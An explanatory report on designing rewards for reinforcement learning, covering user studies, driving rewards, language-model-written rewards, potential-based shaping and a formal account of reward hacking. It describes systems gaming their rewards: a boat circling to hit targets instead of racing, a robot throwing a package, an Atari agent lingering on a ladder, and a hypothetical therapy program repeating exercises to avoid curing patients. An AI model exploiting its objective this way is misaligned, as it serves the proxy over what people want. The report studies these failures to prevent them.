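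Booth and colleagues studied this practice in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. The world is a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some squares. An agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. A good policy is therefore to eat until thirsty, go to the water to drink, and return to the food.

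The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One simple, correct answer is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry.

Trial and error tests a reward together with a particular learner, so the researchers checked whether rewards that work well with one learner also work well with another. They trained ten agents with each of 5,196 combinations of the four numbers and ranked the rewards by how much of the training the agents spent fed. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

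| Setting changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best, as in the lift example, so some reordering is unsurprising. The result for the learning rate is more surprising, because the learning rate doesn't change the task, only how far the learner adjusts its estimates after each step. In a smaller comparison of 107 rewards across four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance may explain part of this, since many of the rewards could be about equally good, but some differences are too large to be due to chance. With one reward, agents stayed fed for more than seven times as many steps at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99, averaged over 1,000 runs.

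The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid. The researchers judged each reward by computing its best policy directly, so that a poor choice of algorithm would not affect the result. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards had a best policy that also achieved the best score. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% did, and the other 53% failed to encode the task.

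Many participants had also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps in a million and submitted one that kept them fed for about 1,000 with the same algorithm. These comparisons used the researchers' settings, so a participant's final choice may still have been the best for their own set-up.

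### Rating situations instead of adding up rewards

Participant P25 submitted these four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Fed** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

P25 reasoned that it is best to be fed and not thirsty, worst to be both hungry and thirsty, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. P25's rewards are sensible as ratings of these four situations, but the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, which leaves it hungry.

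The hardest layout of the smaller grid, where food and water are nine steps apart, shows why. Suppose the agent walks from the water to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, which is about as long as it can expect, and then walks back thirsty. The trip takes 28 steps and earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7, while staying at the water for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Even this trip is lucky, because the agent will usually become thirsty before it reaches the food.

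Whether a reward is right can depend on the layout, as participant P23's reward shows. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 1.0 for being neither, and 0.5 for being only one. If food and water are three steps apart, a similar trip earns 11.35 in 16 steps and staying at the water earns 8, so the agent should go and eat. If they are nine steps apart, the trip earns 14.05 and staying earns 14, so the risk of thirst on the way out makes staying the better choice. Booth and colleagues likewise found this reward valid in the easy layout and invalid in the hard one.

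They concluded that the main cause of the invalid rewards was the way participants thought about them. Most (83%) said something that amounted to rating how good each situation is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The learner maximises the total, so a small reward that is always available can outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. One participant, P23, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5.

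The study covers only one small task, and participants had an hour to work on a problem someone else had set. People may do better with more time on a task they know well. But the participants also had advantages that designers seldom get. They knew the score, the state contained what they needed, and the simple correct reward would have worked with any of the algorithms on offer. Even so, 97% of them added rewards for other things. Booth and colleagues also note that their method does not readily apply where nobody can specify the score, so it is harder to say how often designers go wrong there.

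### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues looked for faults in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They used the eight checks in this table. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning.

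| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Rewards for how to drive, as well as for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Outcomes in an order that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Loopholes | No blatant ones, but one car kept to the middle of a race track when another line was better |
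| Something important missing | Example: passenger comfort |
| The same thing counted twice | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers |

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives an example in which a car that crashes earns more reward than one that stays parked. The car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and −1 for crashing on the next, for a total of 3. A car that never leaves its parking space earns 0.

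Two of the nine rewards put these outcomes in the right order but failed the check on risk. One of them, for a car crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
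|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Let p be the chance of crossing safely. Driving earns the same on average as staying parked when:

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.83$$

Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked unless the car crashes in more than about one attempt in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 km. Under the stricter of the two rewards, driving is better up to about one collision per kilometre, which is still about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. Lowering the intersection reward's break-even rate to one crash in 100,000 attempts would require a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

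Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A learner crashes often at first, so a heavy penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. They also note that one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety standards do not apply.

### Tools for checking a reward

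One precaution is to choose rewards whose total has a plain meaning. Knox's example is a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, which makes the return the negative of the time taken. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. P25's total has no such simple meaning.

Another is to compare the reward's ranking of different outcomes with a person's, as in the driving checks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of examples of behaviour, and the designer works out which example in each pair earns the higher return. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree and there are no ties, the score is:

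$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

One score measures how closely a reward function's ranking of options matches a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash then earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function orders the other five correctly, so its score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Because the score treats every pair as equally important, a reward function can score well and still get the most important pair wrong.

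The score does seem to help designers. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. However, the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's known score. In most real tasks, a person would have to make that ranking, which takes time and may introduce mistakes.

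Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave practitioners a harder problem, choosing eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the score and five did not. Agents trained with the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the second group's. With so few participants, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The work was still slow even with the score. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

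### Rewards written by language models

A language model can do much of this work. Eureka, from 2023, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and Eureka trained a policy with each one that ran. GPT-4 then revised the best program, using a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training. Five rounds from each of five fresh starts could take up to 400 training runs per task. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and found that its rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of them, with an average improvement of 52%.

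Eureka needed a separate measure of success to choose between candidate rewards, and people had already supplied one for every task. It can therefore find a reward that is easy to learn from, but only once somebody can say what success is. It is also a fast, automated form of trial and error. Eureka tested the candidates for each task with a single learning algorithm and fixed settings, so its rewards may suit that algorithm too closely, as people's rewards did in Hungry Thirsty.

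A measure of success can also leave out part of what people want. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed Eureka to have a humanoid robot push a package to a goal. The robot threw the package there instead, which counted as success. Their system, the Reward Design Agent, uses GPT-5 to break the instruction into steps and write a reward for them. GPT-5 then reviews videos of the trained robot and revises the steps and the reward. In one round, it detected that the robot was leaning on the package with its upper body, and changed the reward so that moving the package counted only while both hands were touching it.

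| Tasks and method | Follows the instruction (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The benchmarks' hand-written rewards did worse than both systems and mostly failed on the humanoid tasks. Video analysis seems to account for much of the better behaviour. In a test on two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. GPT-4.1, another language model, gave the scores, so their accuracy depends on its judgement.

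The instruction also made a difference. The humanoid benchmark had a test for success but no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, including a requirement to stay in contact with the package and push it. If they had only asked for the package to reach the goal, throwing it would have followed the instruction, though whether that was acceptable would depend on what was in the package.

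Other recent work tries to reduce the computation these methods need or give them better information. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches through possible rewards more efficiently, but still has to train a policy repeatedly to test them. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes that earlier systems left the language model to infer which incentive had caused a failure, and supplies measurements to help it. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rewards for a whole task tend to become very complex, and divides the task into short, simple parts. But dividing a task can also cause problems. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues found that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket.

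These methods spare the designer the coding and much of the tuning. They would probably have caught P25's mistake too, since an agent that never eats scores zero. They help less when the designer has forgotten something, because it may then be missing from both the instruction and the measure of success. A good language model might infer that a thermostat should allow for an empty house, or that a boiler needs a record of whether it has already run. But the model cannot learn from a simulator's source code how much a particular household would pay to be warm, so someone has to supply that figure or accept the model's estimate.

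## Rewarding steps towards a goal instead of the goal

Even a designer who knows the goal and can measure it may add shaping rewards to speed up learning. For example, a car quickly learns to stay on the road when it is rewarded for staying near the middle of the lane, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Knox and colleagues warn that the same reward, combined with the usual safety rewards, may leave the car permanently stuck behind a slow vehicle. Some of the driving papers they reviewed rewarded overtaking, while others rewarded steering straight or penalised changing lanes. Good drivers mostly follow such habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues add that designers can easily miss the harm because they see the system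 learning faster but don't see that the best policy under the new reward is worse than before.

### A bicycle and a boat

In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning rewards as it approached the goal and losing nothing as it moved away. The bicycle circled its starting point, according to the original passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, although Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal.

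A thermostat can have the same fault. Suppose it earns +1 for each step that brings the room nearer to 70°F and nothing for each step away. A room that swings between 65° and 66° then earns, per step in the long run:

$$\frac{1 + 0}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Swinging between 69° and 70° earns the same reward as repeatedly cooling to 60° and warming back up to 70°. In a room that starts at 65°, the 70° rule earns only 2 more in total than swinging between 65° and 66°, however long the run lasts.

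OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known later case. OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people would understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The system found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Its score was also higher than any possible by completing the course in the normal way.

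OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that the score reflected the aim of finishing the race, and added no reward for progress. The bicycle's designers rewarded reaching the goal but added a faulty reward for progress towards it, whereas the boat's reward left out the goal.

### Progress rewards that cancel out

A simple fix for the bicycle and thermostat rewards is to give −1 for each step away from the goal as well as +1 for each step towards it, so that going round a loop earns nothing. For the thermostat, this is the drive-reduction reward without discounting. On its own, it gives no reason to keep the room at 70° either, so the designer has to add it to the original reward for comfort.

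Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form in 1999. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a path of T steps, these additions come to:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

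Each state along the way adds its potential when the system arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. In a task that never ends, the term for the last state shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then loses exactly Φ(s₀), because they all start in the same state, so their ranking doesn't change.

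Klassen illustrates this with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each move to the right with a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next. The goal has the same potential as the last position.

| | Move right | Move left | Right and back | First position to goal |
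|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus for moving right | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Potential | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus, every trip right and back adds 1 to the total, so the agent can always increase its total by making one more trip before reaching the goal. With the potential, wasted moves lower the total by as much as they did without shaping, but the same reward of 2 still encourages each move to the right.

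The theorem guarantees that the shaped task and the original have the same optimal policies. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate, though a bad potential may slow learning, so designers can take potentials from an unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for instance, takes them from a model that processes both images and text, and improves them during training.

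The drive-reduction reward lacks the γ in the shaping formula, so with discounting it favours small deviations. That preference suits a reward meant to express a goal, but a shaping reward should have no goal of its own, and including the γ removes the preference.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the original reward is well specified. If OpenAI had added a potential to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing the race.

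### The end of an episode

When a run ends, the potential of its last state remains in the total reward because no later step subtracts it. The designer must therefore set the potential to zero wherever a run can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes runs that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

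The ten-step thermostat shows what can happen otherwise. At an energy charge of c = 1.1, the best plan is to heat for six steps and then let the room cool. Suppose the designer adds shaping with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the room's distance from 70°.

| Plan | Original return | Final potential left in | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70° rule | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
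| Heat six steps, then cool | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Heater off | 0 | −10 | 5 |

Keeping the final potential makes the 70° rule score higher than the best plan, because the rule leaves the room warmer when the run ends. Setting the final potential to zero adds 5 to every plan's score, so their ranking doesn't change.

### Why designers often do without it

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly a system will find it. In principle, the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With that potential, every optimal action gets a shaped reward of zero and every other action gets less, so the system could pick the right action without looking ahead. Nobody has the exact value function before training, but a rough estimate may be easy to make. For example, on a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the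 goal divided by 0.8 as the estimate.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding such a potential leads to the same updates as starting the learner with better *Q-values*, its estimates of the return from each action in each state. Sutton and Barto similarly advise putting knowledge about good play into the first estimates of value. But setting those estimates by hand is hard in a large neural network, and shaping avoids this difficulty.

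The starting estimates still matter. Müller and Kudenko trained a system to cross a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential. When all its Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, it learned quickly, though less steadily with 0 than with 0.01. When they started at −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates are too high, every untried action looks attractive, and if they are too low, the system may keep repeating the first poor action it tried.

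A potential can also reward small changes in the wrong direction. Suppose the room is 15° below the target, γ is 0.99 and the potential is again minus the distance. If the room cools by another 0.1°, the shaping reward is 15 − 0.99 × 15.1, or about 0.05. Later steps will cancel this out, but a system that has just begun to learn gets a small reward for making a cold room colder.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested several kinds of shaping on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the run ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps.

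| Shaping reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom | Explored further at first, then learned to avoid the flag |
| The same distance as a potential | Kept the right optimum but did not help learning |
| Greatest distance so far in training, as a potential | Learned to reach the flag sooner |

With the plain distance reward, the car stayed on the slopes and kept collecting reward, because reaching the flag would have ended the reward. The potential removed that incentive, but Lidayan and colleagues suspect that it also penalised the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to gain momentum. A potential based on the greatest distance so far never falls, so the car isn't penalised for rolling back. The 1999 theorem does not cover this potential, because it depends on the history of training instead of the car's current state. Lidayan and colleagues prove separately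 that if a potential is bounded and never falls, any advantage it can give to a worse policy eventually becomes arbitrarily small.

Potential-based shaping also requires the designer to write down the true reward separately, which is hard when the objective is something like good driving. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none described which part of the reward was the true reward and which was shaping, and none discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

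Designers often block the loops they can foresee, in which a system keeps collecting rewards for steps without reaching the goal. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) does this for a system that navigates street scenes. The researchers count the goal as reached within 100 metres of it and give part of the reward within 200 metres. To stop the system from repeatedly collecting these early rewards around the goal, they give each one only once per location, and only if the system is getting closer. A longer route could still collect slightly more reward than a shorter one, so they report only the rewards for reaching the goal.

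Rewards written by language models have the same weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not follow the potential formula and so lack its guarantee. An agent can't keep collecting a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone, but the bonus can still make a worse route score higher than a better one. A bonus at every step is riskier, because the agent can get more reward by finishing late than by finishing early.

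Even so, the driving survey concludes that shaping works well enough to use until something better comes along, provided that designers check for side effects. A reward without the theorem's guarantee may still work, but designers have to test it to find out.

### A small reward in the wrong place

A designer can use a potential to reward a system for moving to a more valuable state. If the designer instead rewards it for being in a valuable state, the system can collect reward by staying there. Marklund and colleagues analyse this mistake in an example with three states. Here, the reward at the goal, M, is 20, and the chance of leaving the common state, ε, is 1 in 100.

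| State | True reward per step | If the system moves | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 1% chance of the middle state, otherwise no change | Common state |
| Middle state | −1 | Goal | Middle state |
| Goal | 20 | Common state | Common state |

The true objective is the highest average reward per step over an unlimited time. The best policy always moves. It spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the middle and one at the goal, and earns 19 over those 102 steps:

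$$\frac{0 - 1 + 20}{102} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose the designer gives the middle state a proxy reward of 1, because the system has to pass through it to reach the goal. The full cycle then has an average proxy reward of 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state gives 1 per step. The system therefore maximizes its proxy reward by going to the middle state and staying there. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can have.

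The proxy reward for the middle state could be much lower than 1, and staying there would still earn more reward than the full cycle. It only has to be above about 0.198, or 1% of the reward at the goal, because the full cycle reaches the goal just once every 102 steps.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward with value if it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

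Here r is the true reward and V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average reward. The constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they do not affect which policy is best. The share β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation.

In the example, the middle state has a true reward of −1, but its value is 18.6 higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away. The goal's value is 19.8 higher than the common state's. Mixing a little value into the reward therefore changes the middle state's reward a lot but hardly changes the goal's.

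| β | Staying in the middle, by the proxy | Full cycle, by the proxy | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |

When β rises past about 0.06, the proxy switches from being imperfect but harmless to producing the worst possible outcome.

Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that scores best on the proxy stays in the middle state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the proof in the paper's extended version, a minimum of 1% is enough when M is above 90,000 and ε is below 1 in 300. These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the case with M = 20 shows. The theorem shows that any given amount of conflation is dangerous in some environment of this kind, not that 1% is dangerous in all environments.

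Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable to this mistake: states with high reward are hard to revisit often, and the system can easily linger in some states with high value but low reward. An ordinary thermostat is at little risk because a room at 70° is both the goal and the most valuable state, and the thermostat can keep the room near that temperature indefinitely. The harm from mixing reward and value therefore depends on the environment and can range from none to severe.

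Using the value as a potential avoids the problem. Each step spent in the middle state then both adds and subtracts that state's value, leaving the true reward of −1.

### Rewards learned from people's choices

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. This could well work, because a person can see that the boat is not racing. But learning rewards from people's choices can also lead to rewarding means as if they were ends, as with Alice's vegetables, because people choose partly for what they expect to come later.

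In a common method of reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people add the value of the state in which the clip ends:

$$\text{appeal of a clip} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

In both models, the chance of choosing a clip depends on how much more appealing it is than the other clip, and two equally appealing clips are equally likely to be chosen.

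Suppose somebody watches two one-step clips that start in the common state. The first ends in the middle state and the second ends where it began. The person will almost certainly prefer the first, because the goal comes next. The learning method has no term for what comes next, so it can fit this preference only by giving the middle state a high reward.

By Theorem 2, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. In the example, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8, up to that constant. Staying in the middle state then earns 18.6 per step, while the full cycle averages only 0.38.

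Theorem 3 shows that a system trained on this learned reward will stay in the middle state for any ε between 0 and 1 if M is above a threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The full cycle is worth making only if M is above 1, so the failure occurs in practically every case where the goal is worth reaching. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the theorems assume unlimited data. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures there too.

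Marklund and colleagues take an example from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and others trained systems to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained system stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. According to Marklund and colleagues, completing the level ends the game and the rewards, while the player can reach the top rung any number of times. A video of the system shows the learned reward rising as the player climbs, which suggests that the reward included some of the value of being close to the goal.

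The result in another game, Private Eye, looks similar but has a different cause. The system moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think that the learned reward function rewarded the system for almost catching the suspect, and they do not count this as conflation.

Their hypothetical example of a therapy program shows how the problem could matter outside games. Treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then extends the time. A program that learned its reward from choices between therapists' transcripts might be rewarded for these short successes in themselves. A cured patient no longer needs the program, so they bring it no more reward. The program could then get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.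 A provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the program might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

Marklund and colleagues state most of the limits of this evidence themselves. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. Their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorems about human choices assume that people know the true value of every state, which they seldom do. People who misjudge what will come later would produce a different error, which may be no smaller. The Atari result shows that something like this happens in practice, but not how often.

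### When rewarding the means helps

In an earlier study, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave a more favourable view of rewarding steps towards a goal. They asked which reward function evolution would give an animal that has to learn within its lifetime. They measured success by fitness, which they kept separate from the reward, and searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

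Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions in the Hungry Thirsty world, where fitness counts the steps in which the agent is not hungry. Each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps, with food and water in randomly chosen corners. Many of the reward functions led to higher fitness than any that depended only on hunger. All of these better functions gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry, although drinking does not directly add to fitness. A positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, even though it describes the goal correctly. Singh and colleagues suspect that, without negative rewards, the agent had too little reason to explore.

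In another test, the agent had to open a closed box and eat the food inside on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward penalised hunger slightly less when a box had just opened. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes before there was anything to gain, and began eating regularly as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating had to start learning then.

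The size of the penalty for thirst mattered a great deal. In the Hungry Thirsty world, the best penalty was 0.04, compared with a reward of 0.5 or 1 for being fed, and only penalties close to that were an improvement. Some rewards led the agent to spend far more time not thirsty, but made this so attractive that it did not eat enough. The best reward was −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both. Because both numbers are negative, an agent that waits at the water loses a little at every step, whereas with participant P25's reward of 0.3 it gained by staying there.

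These results are compatible with those of Marklund and colleagues, who ask which policy is best by the proxy. Singh and colleagues ask how well a particular learner does in a limited time, and they found the right penalty by testing thousands of rewards against a known measure of fitness. With enough time and exploration, their learning method would find the best policy from the reward for eating alone. The extra reward for drinking makes up for the lack of time, so the best amount depends on the learner. A more capable learner needs less extra reward, and Lidayan and colleagues warn that it may also be better at finding ways to exploit that reward.

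## How learning from a wrong reward produces poor behaviour

A trained system can behave badly for two reasons. It may have failed to learn, in which case it scores poorly even on its own reward function. Or it may have learned well from a reward function that ranks the wrong behaviour highest. More or better training should help in the first case, but it can make the behaviour worse in the second.

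### Failure to learn, or learning the wrong thing

When a system behaves poorly, the designer can check whether it failed to learn or the reward function is wrong by using the proxy reward to score both the intended behaviour and the learned one. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the system failed to learn, but if the learned behaviour does, the reward function is at fault.

The thermostat's reward for running its heater is faulty, because leaving the heater on earns 10 and following the 70° rule earns only 7. The CoastRunners boat's reward was also faulty, because the boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the race. But the system that Zaregarizi and Yavari rewarded only for low electricity use failed to learn, since the fixed rules used less electricity and so would have earned more reward.

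A failure to learn can hide a faulty reward. Suppose the thermostat with the heater reward has barely begun training and turns the heater on at random half the time. It earns 5 on average over ten steps, less than the 70° rule earns, so the test correctly shows a failure to learn. If the designer responds by training it for longer, it will learn to heat the room to 75°, so the test is worth repeating whenever the training improves. The test also needs an example of the intended behaviour, such as a hand-written controller or a human demonstration, and for some tasks nobody can supply one.

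Hidden faults of this kind are a concern because learning methods often settle on policies that don't earn the most reward possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a simulated running figure that researchers had used for years. With better-tuned training, the figure learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

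### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues ask when raising the proxy reward could make things worse by the true one. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If J₁ is for the proxy reward and J₂ is for the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

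One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It receives a fixed reward for each room it cleans, and its policy is the set of rooms it chooses to clean.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms scores higher by the proxy and lower in truth |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0, but is truly worth 1 against 2 |
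| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are truly worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1, but are truly worth 2.5 against 3 |

The designer leaves rooms out in the first two rows and ignores differences between rooms in the last two. Leaving rooms out is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any one included room. A designer who doesn't know the true values precisely will have trouble checking this, since the last two rows differ only in the value of the kitchen.

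An unhackable proxy can still give a disappointing result. In the first row, the robot earns the maximum reward while leaving the kitchen dirty. The proxy in the last row is hackable, but it works well when the robot has time for the whole house, because the robot gets the most reward by cleaning all three rooms, which is also the best result under the true reward. If the robot's battery lasts only long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it will clean the attic and bedroom, though the owner would have preferred the kitchen. The smaller battery has made the proxy misspecified, even though the proxy and the house are the same.

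The main theorem covers Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions, where the system can reach every state. If the system can follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward ranks them all equal. So a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, but still useful, is always hackable.

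The robot example shows why randomness matters when we compare two policies under the safe proxy from the first row. One policy cleans only the attic. The other always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
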